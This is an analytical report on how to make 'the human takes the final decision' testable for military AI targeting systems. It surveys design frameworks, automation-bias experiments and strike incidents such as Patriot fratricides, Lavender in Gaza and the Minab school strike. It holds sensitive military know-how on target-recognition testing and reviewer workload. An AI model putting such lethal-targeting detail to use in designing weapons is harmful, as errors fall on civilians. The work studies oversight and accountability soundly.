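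The percentage shows only that the questions apply to a recogniser. For example, the question of whether developers can trace a result back to the training data applies even if they kept no records. The engineers left the other five chapters for later, including the one on human oversight, which is the most relevant to the promise that a human will make the final decision.

The FCAS working group discussed the trial in April 2021. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), a participant objected that ALTAI was so general that it applied equally to Facebook and self-driving cars, and that nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. The participant proposed studying particular uses in detail, with pilots present, and then giving engineers an "ethics roadmap" of design requirements.

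The same meeting showed why that might work better. The group looked at an early sketch of the SA-22 scenario, which gave the operator 30 seconds to decide. Someone pointed out that this was very unrealistic in an aircraft, where people usually have three to five seconds. Participants concluded that the design had to create more time for the operator, for example by collecting and processing data earlier. A general question about oversight would probably not have produced that number. A checklist is better at catching omissions, such as a team that forgot to plan a log.

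### Starting from values

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, begins with the people a system affects. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) presents it as a way for organisations to build responsible systems. The standard governs the process but does not prescribe which values should take priority. The table shows the steps, with an invented example for the SA-22 recogniser.

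| Step | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Describes who uses the system, where, and whom it affects | Drone operators, their commanders, and families living near the targets |
| Values | Asks what good or harm the system could do, how it could change people's character, and which duties apply | Civilian safety, responsibility, relief from tiring work |
| Ranking | Decides which values take priority, with the organisation's leaders publicly endorsing them | Civilian safety ranks above relief |
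| Ethical value requirements | States what each value demands of the system or the organisation | Operators must have evidence besides the software's label |
| System requirements and risk treatment | Turns these demands into features, and plans for what could defeat them | The display shows a radar reading; if the enemy jams the radar, it marks the label "unconfirmed" |

The team keeps a value register, a record that lets auditors see why a feature exists and which risks the engineers accepted.

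The step from a value to a feature is the hardest to picture. Koch included slides by Spiekermann that break it into three levels: a value, a quality people can perceive, and the feature that makes that quality possible. In a forest, the value is vitality, the quality is freshness, and the feature is the trees' production of oxygen. For the recogniser, the value might be responsibility, the quality would be that operators can give a reason for confirming a target, and the feature would be the radar reading. Only a trial can show whether adding a radar display gives operators better reasons.

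Koch's slides also list ten principles for organisations that use the method. Organisations should, for instance, consult critics, be willing to abandon a system on ethical grounds, and avoid outside services that they can neither control nor access. Avoiding such services would be difficult for FCAS, because many companies supply its parts. Even the team that built the Ethical AI Demonstrator received its recogniser as a black box.

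#### The values of the German armed forces

Hofstetter and Verbovszky apply the method to the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*. *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership", is the Bundeswehr's moral code. It treats soldiers as citizens in uniform, who must judge for themselves whether an order is legal and moral. Hofstetter has a stake in showing that the method works, because she leads the work on values for GhostPlay, a Bundeswehr-funded project on AI for fast combat decisions, and co-manages a company in the field.

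To identify the values, the project interviewed ten officers in 2022, a sample Hofstetter and Verbovszky call non-representative. The officers associated the code with a wide range of ideas, including adventurousness and zeitgeist. One general said that some people would define ethical as "when we win and the others lose". Another officer argued that winning requires working at machine speed, which means taking the human out, and said that this always causes great horror.

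Hofstetter and Verbovszky attribute the variety partly to the lack of an objective morality and partly to language, which they consider too imprecise about values for engineers to work from. They also regard transparency and technical robustness, two of ALTAI's seven chapters, as ordinary quality attributes that software specifications used to include routinely.

If ten officers from one army differ this much, the ranking of values will depend heavily on whom the team invites. IEEE 7000 cannot remove that dependence, but the register records whose ranking prevailed. Some parts of the code are more precise than the word "value" suggests. One officer described a duty to pause and speak up when someone orders something obviously criminal or suicidal. An engineer could start from that duty and write a requirement that any operator shall be able to halt an attack and that the system shall pass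 the reason to the commander.

### Starting from the moral decision

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. They require that humans, not machines, make all such decisions, with enough time and information to do so. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has already made.

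Their naval examples show how quickly this becomes difficult. A guided torpedo carries out a decision people made when they launched it. A mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship follows a vaguer instruction. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has to interpret "threat" for itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that nobody can clearly define the boundary, and that experts must judge whether a machine has some freedom to interpret its orders.

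They also exclude any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would rule out the SA-22 recogniser, because its label influences whether the operator attacks. It would rule out almost any useful decision-support system for the same reason. To turn the rule into a requirement, an engineer would have to say how much influence is too much, which critics of the final-decision principle also leave open.

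Van Diggelen and colleagues' account of timing is easier to apply. They recommend settling as much as possible in advance, when people have more time, and keeping the means to make last-minute changes, because people know more at the moment of decision.

Van Diggelen's (2023) summary of *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* describes mixed control, a way of sharing the work between human and machine. The machine does the tasks that raise no moral question, and the human takes over when they notice one. This reduces the operator's workload, but it depends on someone noticing in time. Van Diggelen also mentions a machine that only recognises morally sensitive situations and leaves the decisions to people. Engineers could test this by adding a school bus to some scenes and counting how often the machine raises an alarm.

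#### Keeping the requirements up to date

A second TNO group, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, spreads the work over a system's whole life. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* connects four loops: governance, design, development and operation. Rules are passed inward from one loop to the next, from governance to operation, and experience is passed back out.

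They illustrate the loops with a fictional base in a city. Attackers keep driving cars full of explosives at its gate, so the commander installs rapid-fire guns that a guard can order to fire automatically within a set zone, where there may be bystanders. Lawyers review the guns before use, and their findings lead to requirements for the guard's screen and for what the guns do when something fails. The guards train on the system. Later incidents may change the training, the design or even the ethical guidelines.

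Heijnen and colleagues warn that programmers should not decide during development how a moral value affects the guns' behaviour, because that choice belongs in design. They also say that the stage between development and use, when someone adjusts the system to a particular mission, is neglected and lacks methods. At the gate, someone draws the firing zone during this stage, so this stage may affect bystanders more than anything a programmer does.

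Heijnen and colleagues list methods beyond software, including training, rules on where a force may use a system, and a fence around the area where the machine works. A fence might protect bystanders more reliably than a better screen. But the example gives no figure for the acceptable risk to bystanders, and Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation.

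### Blanks in the NATO requirements

A NATO research group drafted requirements in wording closer to that of a contract. Boardman and McNeish describe the group's four years of work, which builds on six conditions for human control. For each condition, the group wrote examples of what a system "SHALL" provide, with the measurable part in square brackets. One example requires "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The right-hand column below replaces the bracketed parts with invented values for the SA-22 recogniser.

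| What the human needs | A possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can confirm, reject or ask for more information on every detection, and no answer is preselected |
| Ability to change what the system does | An order to hold fire takes effect within 2 seconds in 99 of 100 attempts |
| Time | The operator has 30 seconds per detection, and silence means no attack |
| Understanding of the situation | Operators correctly state whether anyone is within 200 metres in 9 of 10 scenes |
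| Understanding of the system | Operators notice a failed sensor within 10 seconds in 9 of 10 cases |
| Ability to predict the system | Operators correctly predict what the drone will do when the link fails in 9 of 10 cases |

Engineers can check the first three mostly by testing the equipment. The others require people as test subjects, and Boardman and McNeish expect acceptance tests to include trials with users in live or simulated settings.

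They leave each project to fill in the blanks because no single arrangement suits every use. That is reasonable, but it gives a lot of power to whoever fills them in. A supplier whose system allows three seconds for a decision has a reason to call that sufficient. The buyer could prevent this by setting the values before seeing any product, based on trials that show how long trained people need.

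Boardman and McNeish also warn that people may lose control when several systems work together, even if they control each one separately. If three drones each give the same operator 30 seconds to respond and all report at once, the operator has an average of ten seconds for each. The time requirement would therefore have to apply to the operator's whole workload.

### What three projects produced

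#### Athena AI

Software from the Australian company Athena AI looks for people and objects that soldiers must not attack, including non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of injury or surrender, and alerts the operator to them. This reverses the usual task of target recognition. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company and its partners designed the software. Bornstein works for Athena AI, and other co-authors belonged to the research centre that helped design the system's legal and ethical support.

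A former military legal officer first wrote scenarios in which people had to make difficult decisions with little intelligence to go on. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists then held workshops to discuss how AI could help apply the law of war and what that might look like in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months against the software's performance and changes in the law. The team also keeps a risk matrix that lists each ethical risk, the action it requires, the person responsible and the deadline.

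This is a more complete chain from principle to product than ALTAI yielded for FCAS. The team made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator. But outside specialists were still running tests in 2022, and Roberson and colleagues reported no results for the indicator. The design also creates a risk that an operator will take the absence of an alert as permission to attack. Testers would need to count the protected people the software misses and how often operators then attack them.

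#### Three scenarios from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB

In January 2025, engineers from the German sensor company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB applied five principles (traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability) to three scenarios. Their paper, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, includes sketches of the screens but no user trial.

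In the first scenario, a submarine officer scans the surface through a periscope camera, and the software cannot determine whether one vessel is civilian or military. The engineers tested this with a photograph of a whaling boat. Their classifier assigned 28 percent to "training ship", which they treat as fairly civilian, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", which is military. The screen shows a warning about the uncertainty, the consequences of either mistake, and a heatmap for each answer. In the scenario, the officer zooms in on the part of the image that suggested a warship, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

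The heatmap helps only because the officer can recognise the harpoon. The warning also appears only when the software's confidence is low, and a recogniser that was not trained on whaling boats could just as well classify one as a warship with 95 percent confidence. The two scores add up to only 48 percent, so if the scores for all 20 classes total 100 percent, the other 18 classes account for more than half. A screen meant to separate civilian from military vessels should add up the scores for all civilian classes and for all military classes.

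The second scenario concerns an army camp. The software detects a group of people approaching but cannot determine whether they are playing, running or digging. Closer cameras show that they are children, and the software recommends asking the local police to lead them away. The officer can act sooner than the software suggests, or wait, which matters if a scout has radioed in a report.

In both scenarios, the officer must click to confirm that they have seen important information, and the system logs each click. An engineer can easily verify this, but the clicks do not support the white paper's claim that following the rules and procedures "guarantees informed decisions".

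In their third scenario, the software does more of the legal work. A chat assistant tells an operator in a city that an enemy vehicle beside a school is not an eligible target. It later reports that a hostile convoy has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves the target. The engineers insist that the human remains the final and sole decision-maker, but they do not describe how the operator verifies the answer or how long it takes. A requirement would have to cover verification, since the human's role as decision-maker depends on it.

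#### PADTHAI-MM

The best-documented attempt to test a design method comes from American intelligence work. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts from a scorecard that turns the intelligence community's standards for good analysis into nine criteria for AI, including whether a system shows its sources, states its uncertainty and offers alternatives. A team identifies the users' needs, sets a target score for each criterion and designs features to reach it. Outsiders then rate a mock-up and, later, a working prototype. If the ratings fall short, the team redesigns.

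Cohen and colleagues used the method to build a tool that summarises texts for analysts. They made a rich version with explanations and background information, and a bare version that worked like a black box. In the first experiment, 17 people recruited online watched a presentation of the rich version and 26 watched one of the bare version. The group that saw the rich version rated it significantly higher on eight of the nine criteria and trusted it more.

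The team could not find suitable data to build that tool, so they redesigned it to search thousands of fictitious news reports for signs of a terrorist plot. In the second experiment, 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security each used one version, assigned at random. The rich version again had higher average ratings on eight criteria. On trust, Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in how users viewed the tool's purpose. Analysts using the rich version took ten minutes longer on average.

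These results show that designers can achieve the ratings they aim for, but the evidence is limited because they built the rich version around the same criteria that participants used to judge it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that higher ratings do not necessarily mean better performance. Participants may have spent the extra ten minutes checking carefully or finding the right tab. The FCAS operators want relief, so a slower tool would be worthwhile for them only if it led to better decisions. A requirement should therefore measure decision quality directly.

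### One requirement, worked through

Koch's slides warn that specifying how an AI should behave in any detail is very difficult. A project can avoid part of this difficulty by specifying what the operator and the software must achieve together. Starting from "the human takes the final decision", a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose a situation.** An operator watches images from a drone over land, the radio link works, and the drone may attack only vehicles that the operator has confirmed.
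2. **Ask what would show that the operator decides.** One sign is that the operator refuses when the software is wrong.
3. **Make it observable.** Testers plant false targets, such as crane trucks that the software labels SA-22 at 90 percent, and count the refusals.
4. **Set the values.** In realistic trials, the operator shall reject at least 90 percent of planted false targets within the time allowed, here 30 seconds.
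5. **Calculate the size of the test.** For 95 percent confidence, the formula for failure-free tests of software requires 29 trials without a miss.

This short test is harsh on good operators. Someone who rejects 95 percent of false targets, and so comfortably meets the requirement, would still fail it about three times out of four. Testers can allow some misses, as long as they fix the number beforehand and run more trials:

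| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that an operator who rejects 95% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |

The requirement also has a loophole, because an operator who rejects everything will pass. It needs to be paired with a second requirement, such as "The operator shall confirm at least 80 percent of real SA-22s within the same time." As with Koch's thresholds, setting the two numbers means trading one harm against another, so someone in authority should choose them openly.

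The word "realistic" adds more testing time than any other part of the requirement. If the software is wrong in 2 of 100 detections, operators would have to review 1,450 detections, on average, to see 29 false ones. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 12 hours. Testers could save time by making every second detection false, but operators would soon learn to be suspicious and would probably catch more mistakes than on an ordinary night shift.

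The false targets must also vary, because an operator who rejects 29 crane trucks has shown only that they can recognise crane trucks. Some false targets should be decoys, others should be SA-22s belonging to a friendly state, and a separate team should choose them all, as an enemy would. Testers should first show each scene to specialists who have the same display and unlimited time. If the specialists cannot find the mistake, the project needs a better sensor, and failing the operator would be unfair.

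Finally, the requirement has to state whether it applies to each operator or to the average. If half the operators reject 99 percent of false targets and the other half reject 81 percent, the average is 90 percent. But the driver of a crane truck mistaken for a target would be about 19 times as likely to die under one of the weaker operators as under one of the stronger ones.

### What a pass would leave open

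The 30 seconds suit a drone operator at a desk. A pilot with three to five seconds to decide would need a separate test and might well fail it. If so, the system would not be allowed to rely on the pilot's approval as a safeguard.

The trials also begin only after the software has marked a vehicle. Testers learn nothing about the SA-22s it misses unless they include unmarked ones in the scenes and ask the operators to search for them. Trials also put no lives at risk, and an operator who calmly rejects a label in a simulator may confirm it when friendly aircraft are in danger or when a superior has just complained about the last refusal.

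A more basic gap is that a false target is only one reason to refuse. Even if the vehicle beside the farmhouse is a real SA-22, the operator may need to refuse the strike because of the people in the house. Testers could add such scenes, but they would need to know the right answers. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters shoot at American soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that may contain families. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. Each choice puts different people at risk, and van Diggelen and colleagues find that the principles of distinction and proportionality offer little guidance.

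A panel of experienced officers and lawyers could decide the right answers in extreme cases. They would presumably agree that nobody may destroy a full school to hit one truck, and testers could fail an operator who tried. Where the panel disagreed, the test could check only whether the operator had noticed the relevant facts, such as the washing on a balcony, and had time to consider them. The weighing of lives can therefore be written as a testable requirement only for clear cases, where it takes little judgment.

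Respect for dignity is even harder to write as a testable requirement. Hofstetter and Verbovszky explain that *Innere Führung* obliges German soldiers to respect the enemy's dignity as well as their own. Someone might conclude that no person should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them. Engineers could guarantee the operator a minimum time to consider this and an image of the target, but no sensor can establish that the operator did consider it. Legislators could instead forbid machines to select people as targets. Engineers could verify that a system obeys the ban, but the legislators would still be the ones judging what dignity requires.

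Information, time, the power to refuse and records are much easier to turn into testable requirements. Testers can ask operators what they know, time their decisions and send orders to stop. To test records, they could give the log to an investigator who was not present and require that person to reproduce exactly what the operator saw. The technical side of the power to refuse is just as easy to check. One requirement could be that a rejected vehicle shall not become a target on another screen unless the earlier rejection appears beside it. Whether a lieutenant dares to use that power depends on their superiors, and testers would have to assess it through interviews and personnel decisions.

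### What would count as success?

Koch and others who want to design the principle in from the start could accept the 90 percent requirement if operators rejected more false targets with the assistance than without it and a particular person remained responsible for each attack. The trial would then provide the evidence that the Ethical AI Demonstrator has so far lacked.

Supporters of certification would compare the operator and software together with the software alone. Suppose the software marks 1,000 vehicles as targets and is wrong about 20 of them. An operator who meets both requirements exactly rejects 18 of those 20, but also 196 of the 980 real targets. Cummings could reasonably ask whether saving the people in the 18 vehicles is worth leaving 196 air-defence vehicles in action.

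Those who want to move human judgement to the command level would test the commander. Before a mission, testers could describe 29 situations, including a jammed link and a target that drives towards a village, and ask the commander what the drone would do in each. A commander who cannot predict this is signing an order without knowing what it permits. The testers would also count how often the drone broke the order's terms.

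Critics who doubt the value of a final human decision would want a trial that began earlier and included scenes with families and SA-22s that the software never marked. Testers would also reorder the list between trials, and could advise the armed force not to buy the system.

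## Does the person with the last word decide?

A trial with planted false targets would measure how often operators refuse when the software is wrong. The closest published evidence comes from experiments in which people make a judgement, receive advice, and then confirm or change their answer. They changed their answer to match the advice in anywhere from under a tenth to about two-thirds of cases. Much of the difference probably depends on whether they had anything to check the advice against.

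### Experiments with cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the tail, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers told cadets that the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and varied this from round to round. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries.

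The main results concern the five easier aircraft, for which a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are the same errors as a share of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

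Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI help explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft, while the public managed 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

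Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told that testing was still going on. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

The 8.3 percent figure probably underestimates the danger when a person has to approve attacks. It counts only cadets who switched to the wrong answer. It omits cadets who misidentified an aircraft and then heard the AI agree, though they would also have approved a wrong target. The experiment also could not test what happens when software overlooks a target and raises no alert.

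The experiment's finding that cadets "rejected" correct advice in 44 percent of trials is probably misleading, though it seems to show a much larger problem with distrust. The calculation covers 516 trials, which is close to the total number in which cadets received AI advice (about four-ninths of the easier rounds, or about 524 trials). It therefore appears to include the many trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

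These cadets will become officers, which makes them better stand-ins for trained crews than most volunteers. But they identified aircraft from partly obscured images in a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no enemy trying to deceive them. They also answered before seeing any advice, whereas an operator using the Ethical AI Demonstrator sees the software's marker first.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether advice also changes judgements about whose lives to risk. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war.

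The assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 percent) or a human (48 percent). The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

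The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that advice made the cadets' judgement worse. It also had no control group that answered three times without advice, and some people might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a system that suggests how to weigh civilian harm could influence the judgement of proportionality, which Koch thinks engineers must leave to people.

### Experiments with the public

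Participants deferred to the machine most often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

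When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67 percent in the second, which had 423. They changed their decision on whether to kill about as often. In the second experiment, the accuracy of their identifications fell from 65 percent to 41 percent after the robot disagreed. The robot's advice was random, and participants did worse than chance because they gave up more right answers than wrong ones.

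Making the machine less humanlike hardly helped. Participants still reversed 65 percent of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, compared with 68 percent for a humanoid that talked and gestured. Participants' own confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

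Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. A crew that works with a recogniser for months might find out whether it is useful, but only if someone tells the crew what each strike hit.

The 702 people in the West Point comparison came from a survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. Those with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. The sample provides little evidence about experts, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions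 about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 West Point cadets.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the advice | Answers changed | What participants could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Right or wrong at random | 8% when the AI was wrong | A guide to aircraft features |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | No correct answer | 48% after the first advice | Nothing factual |
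| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 members of the public | Random | 58% and 67% when the robot disagreed | Only their memory |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | Right or wrong at random | 23% after any advice, among the 702 young, educated people | A guide to aircraft features |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some count only disagreements and others include advice that matched the first answer. But the difference between the cadets with a guide and the participants relying on memory is probably too large for the counting methods to explain all of it.

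### Patriot, the *Vincennes* and a van in Syria

Patriot's record is less reassuring than the FCAS minutes suggest. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The established practice was to default to the automated settings, and a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has little time to look for other evidence. That practice may therefore have mattered more than anyone's judgement at the moment of firing.

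People can also make the opposite mistake, by dismissing a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgement. The crew had the last word, and their decision changed the outcome for the worse.

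*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 attack that involved newer software. It took place while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, 300 metres away in the Syrian village of Barisha. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse images, detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

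The information about Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The men's status remains disputed, because the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven may have correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to establish who was in it during the raid, and Shabibi does not say what else the commander checked.

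Without records, such cases reveal little about human approval in general. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether a particular deadly strike was among 85 that an official had described as using AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they do not cover the technology used to select the target. Investigators need to know whether software was involved before they can tell whether a person corrected it.

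### Target generation in Gaza

Israeli forces used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to search databases and recommend targets in Gaza. It is much less certain how carefully people checked those recommendations.

The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that in the early days of the war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members. According to Keating's summary of the report, they did so despite evidence that as many as 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. According to early accounts, operators also had only seconds to decide. If both claims are right, soldiers who approved 100 names would have approved up to ten by mistake, with almost no chance of noticing.

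Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, whoever set the required confidence level made the main decision, rather than the operator. Operators may still have lacked the time or information to catch mistakes. If commanders had accepted an error rate of 10 percent, an operator who followed the rules perfectly would still have approved wrong targets.

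### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported at least 175, most of them children.

The mistake fairly clearly came from an outdated target database. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door and was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, drawing on American newspaper reports, writes that people later reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that the images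 were seven years old.

The reviewers probably had enough time. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for a fixed target like this one. Central Command keeps a list that took decades to build, military lawyers examine it, and reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one, and reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to.

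AI's role is still disputed. In reports from March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target lists, and officials in the *New York Times* account that Gizmodo summarised called AI an unlikely cause. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The view that a human made the final call is a belief held by David Petraeus, a retired general, rather than a finding. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in October. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that the officer in charge had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held on to it.

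These accounts are largely compatible. By 2026 Maven had become a full command system, built by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a speech in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer explained how Maven was used in Iran. It combined radar, satellite and drone data into one picture, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and proposed how to attack. Maven could therefore have recommended a site that people had wrongly left in the database, and a person could have approved it. American policy requires humans to select all targets, so a human decision at the end would be expected.

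Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it turned that intelligence into an attack faster and with fewer chances to verify it. Defense One concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it, and witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). For Minab, however, there is stronger evidence that the data was bad than that people lacked time to check it. Several reviews, carried out at an ordinary human pace over several years, had also missed the school.

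Speed may have mattered more across the whole campaign. The United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. If ten reviewers had each worked 12 hours a day for the two days before the attack, they would have had 14 minutes for each target. A single reviewer would have had 86 seconds. The Intercept (2026) reports that, according to Central Command's commander, its team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that a handful of posts were refilled for the Iran campaign. Nobody knows whether a full team would have identified the school, but a business directory listed it, so someone whose job was to look for civilians might well have found it.

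After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it would review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Keating mentions this change but no test of it. The change would have helped at Minab only if the second review had found the analyst's note from 2019 or fetched newer images, because checking the same database again would have produced the same answer.

### The Chinese ship

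In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran, believing it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the resulting intelligence report was "entirely false", as Keating recounts it. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, which one source thought had almost started a war.

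The report relies on unnamed sources and does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, but that is hard to establish without knowing whether the analyst ignored evidence against the AI's answer. An analyst who had no other evidence would have made a different mistake by failing to look for any.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that software for processing intelligence raises different problems from software that nominates targets. On the ship, an operator looking at a marker on a screen knows that software put it there. A commander reading an intelligence report sees a colleague's conclusion, and may make the final decision without knowing that the conclusion came from AI. A rule could address this by requiring analysts to state in each report which claims came from software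 and which ones a person had confirmed from another source.

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose software nominates 60 targets an hour and two reviewers divide them equally, which leaves two minutes for each if neither takes a break. If 5 percent of the nominations are wrong, three mistakes arrive every hour. The number that get through depends on the detection rate, *d*, which is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewers reject:

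mistakes approved per hour = 60 × 0.05 × (1 − d)

| Detection rate | Mistakes approved per hour | Mistakes approved in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | About 7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.7 | About 65 |

None of the experiments above measured this rate for trained reviewers, and the 5 percent is also an assumption. Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe today's software, but they suggest that even reviewers who try hard will sometimes reject correct nominations or approve wrong ones.

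Having both reviewers look at everything may not help. Each would then have one minute per nomination instead of two. If a reviewer catches 50 percent of mistakes in two minutes but only 30 percent in one, two reviewers would together catch 51 percent if their misses are independent, and fewer if they tend to miss the same mistakes.

More time also helps only with mistakes that the reviewer could find. The detection rate is the share of mistakes that leave a visible trace in the reviewer's information, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer notices the trace. The figures below are invented to show how differently the two remedies can work.

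| Arrangement | Mistakes with a visible trace | Chance of noticing the trace | Detection rate | Mistakes approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, two minutes per nomination | 60% | 80% | 48% | 1.56 |
| Four reviewers, four minutes per nomination | 60% | 95% | 57% | 1.29 |
| Two reviewers with an additional source | 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.84 |

For reviewers at Minab who had only the old images, the share of mistakes they could see was close to zero, so even a week of studying the site would have helped little. Correcting the database would have worked better because it would have removed the mistake before review. In the example, halving the share of wrong nominations would also halve the number of wrong nominations approved in every row.

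### When review catches errors

The best-supported condition is that reviewers have information from outside the software. The cadets who could consult a guide seldom followed wrong advice, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and usually deferred. The two groups differ in other respects, but Minab also supports this condition. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the most effective designs against automation bias made people verify the output themselves.

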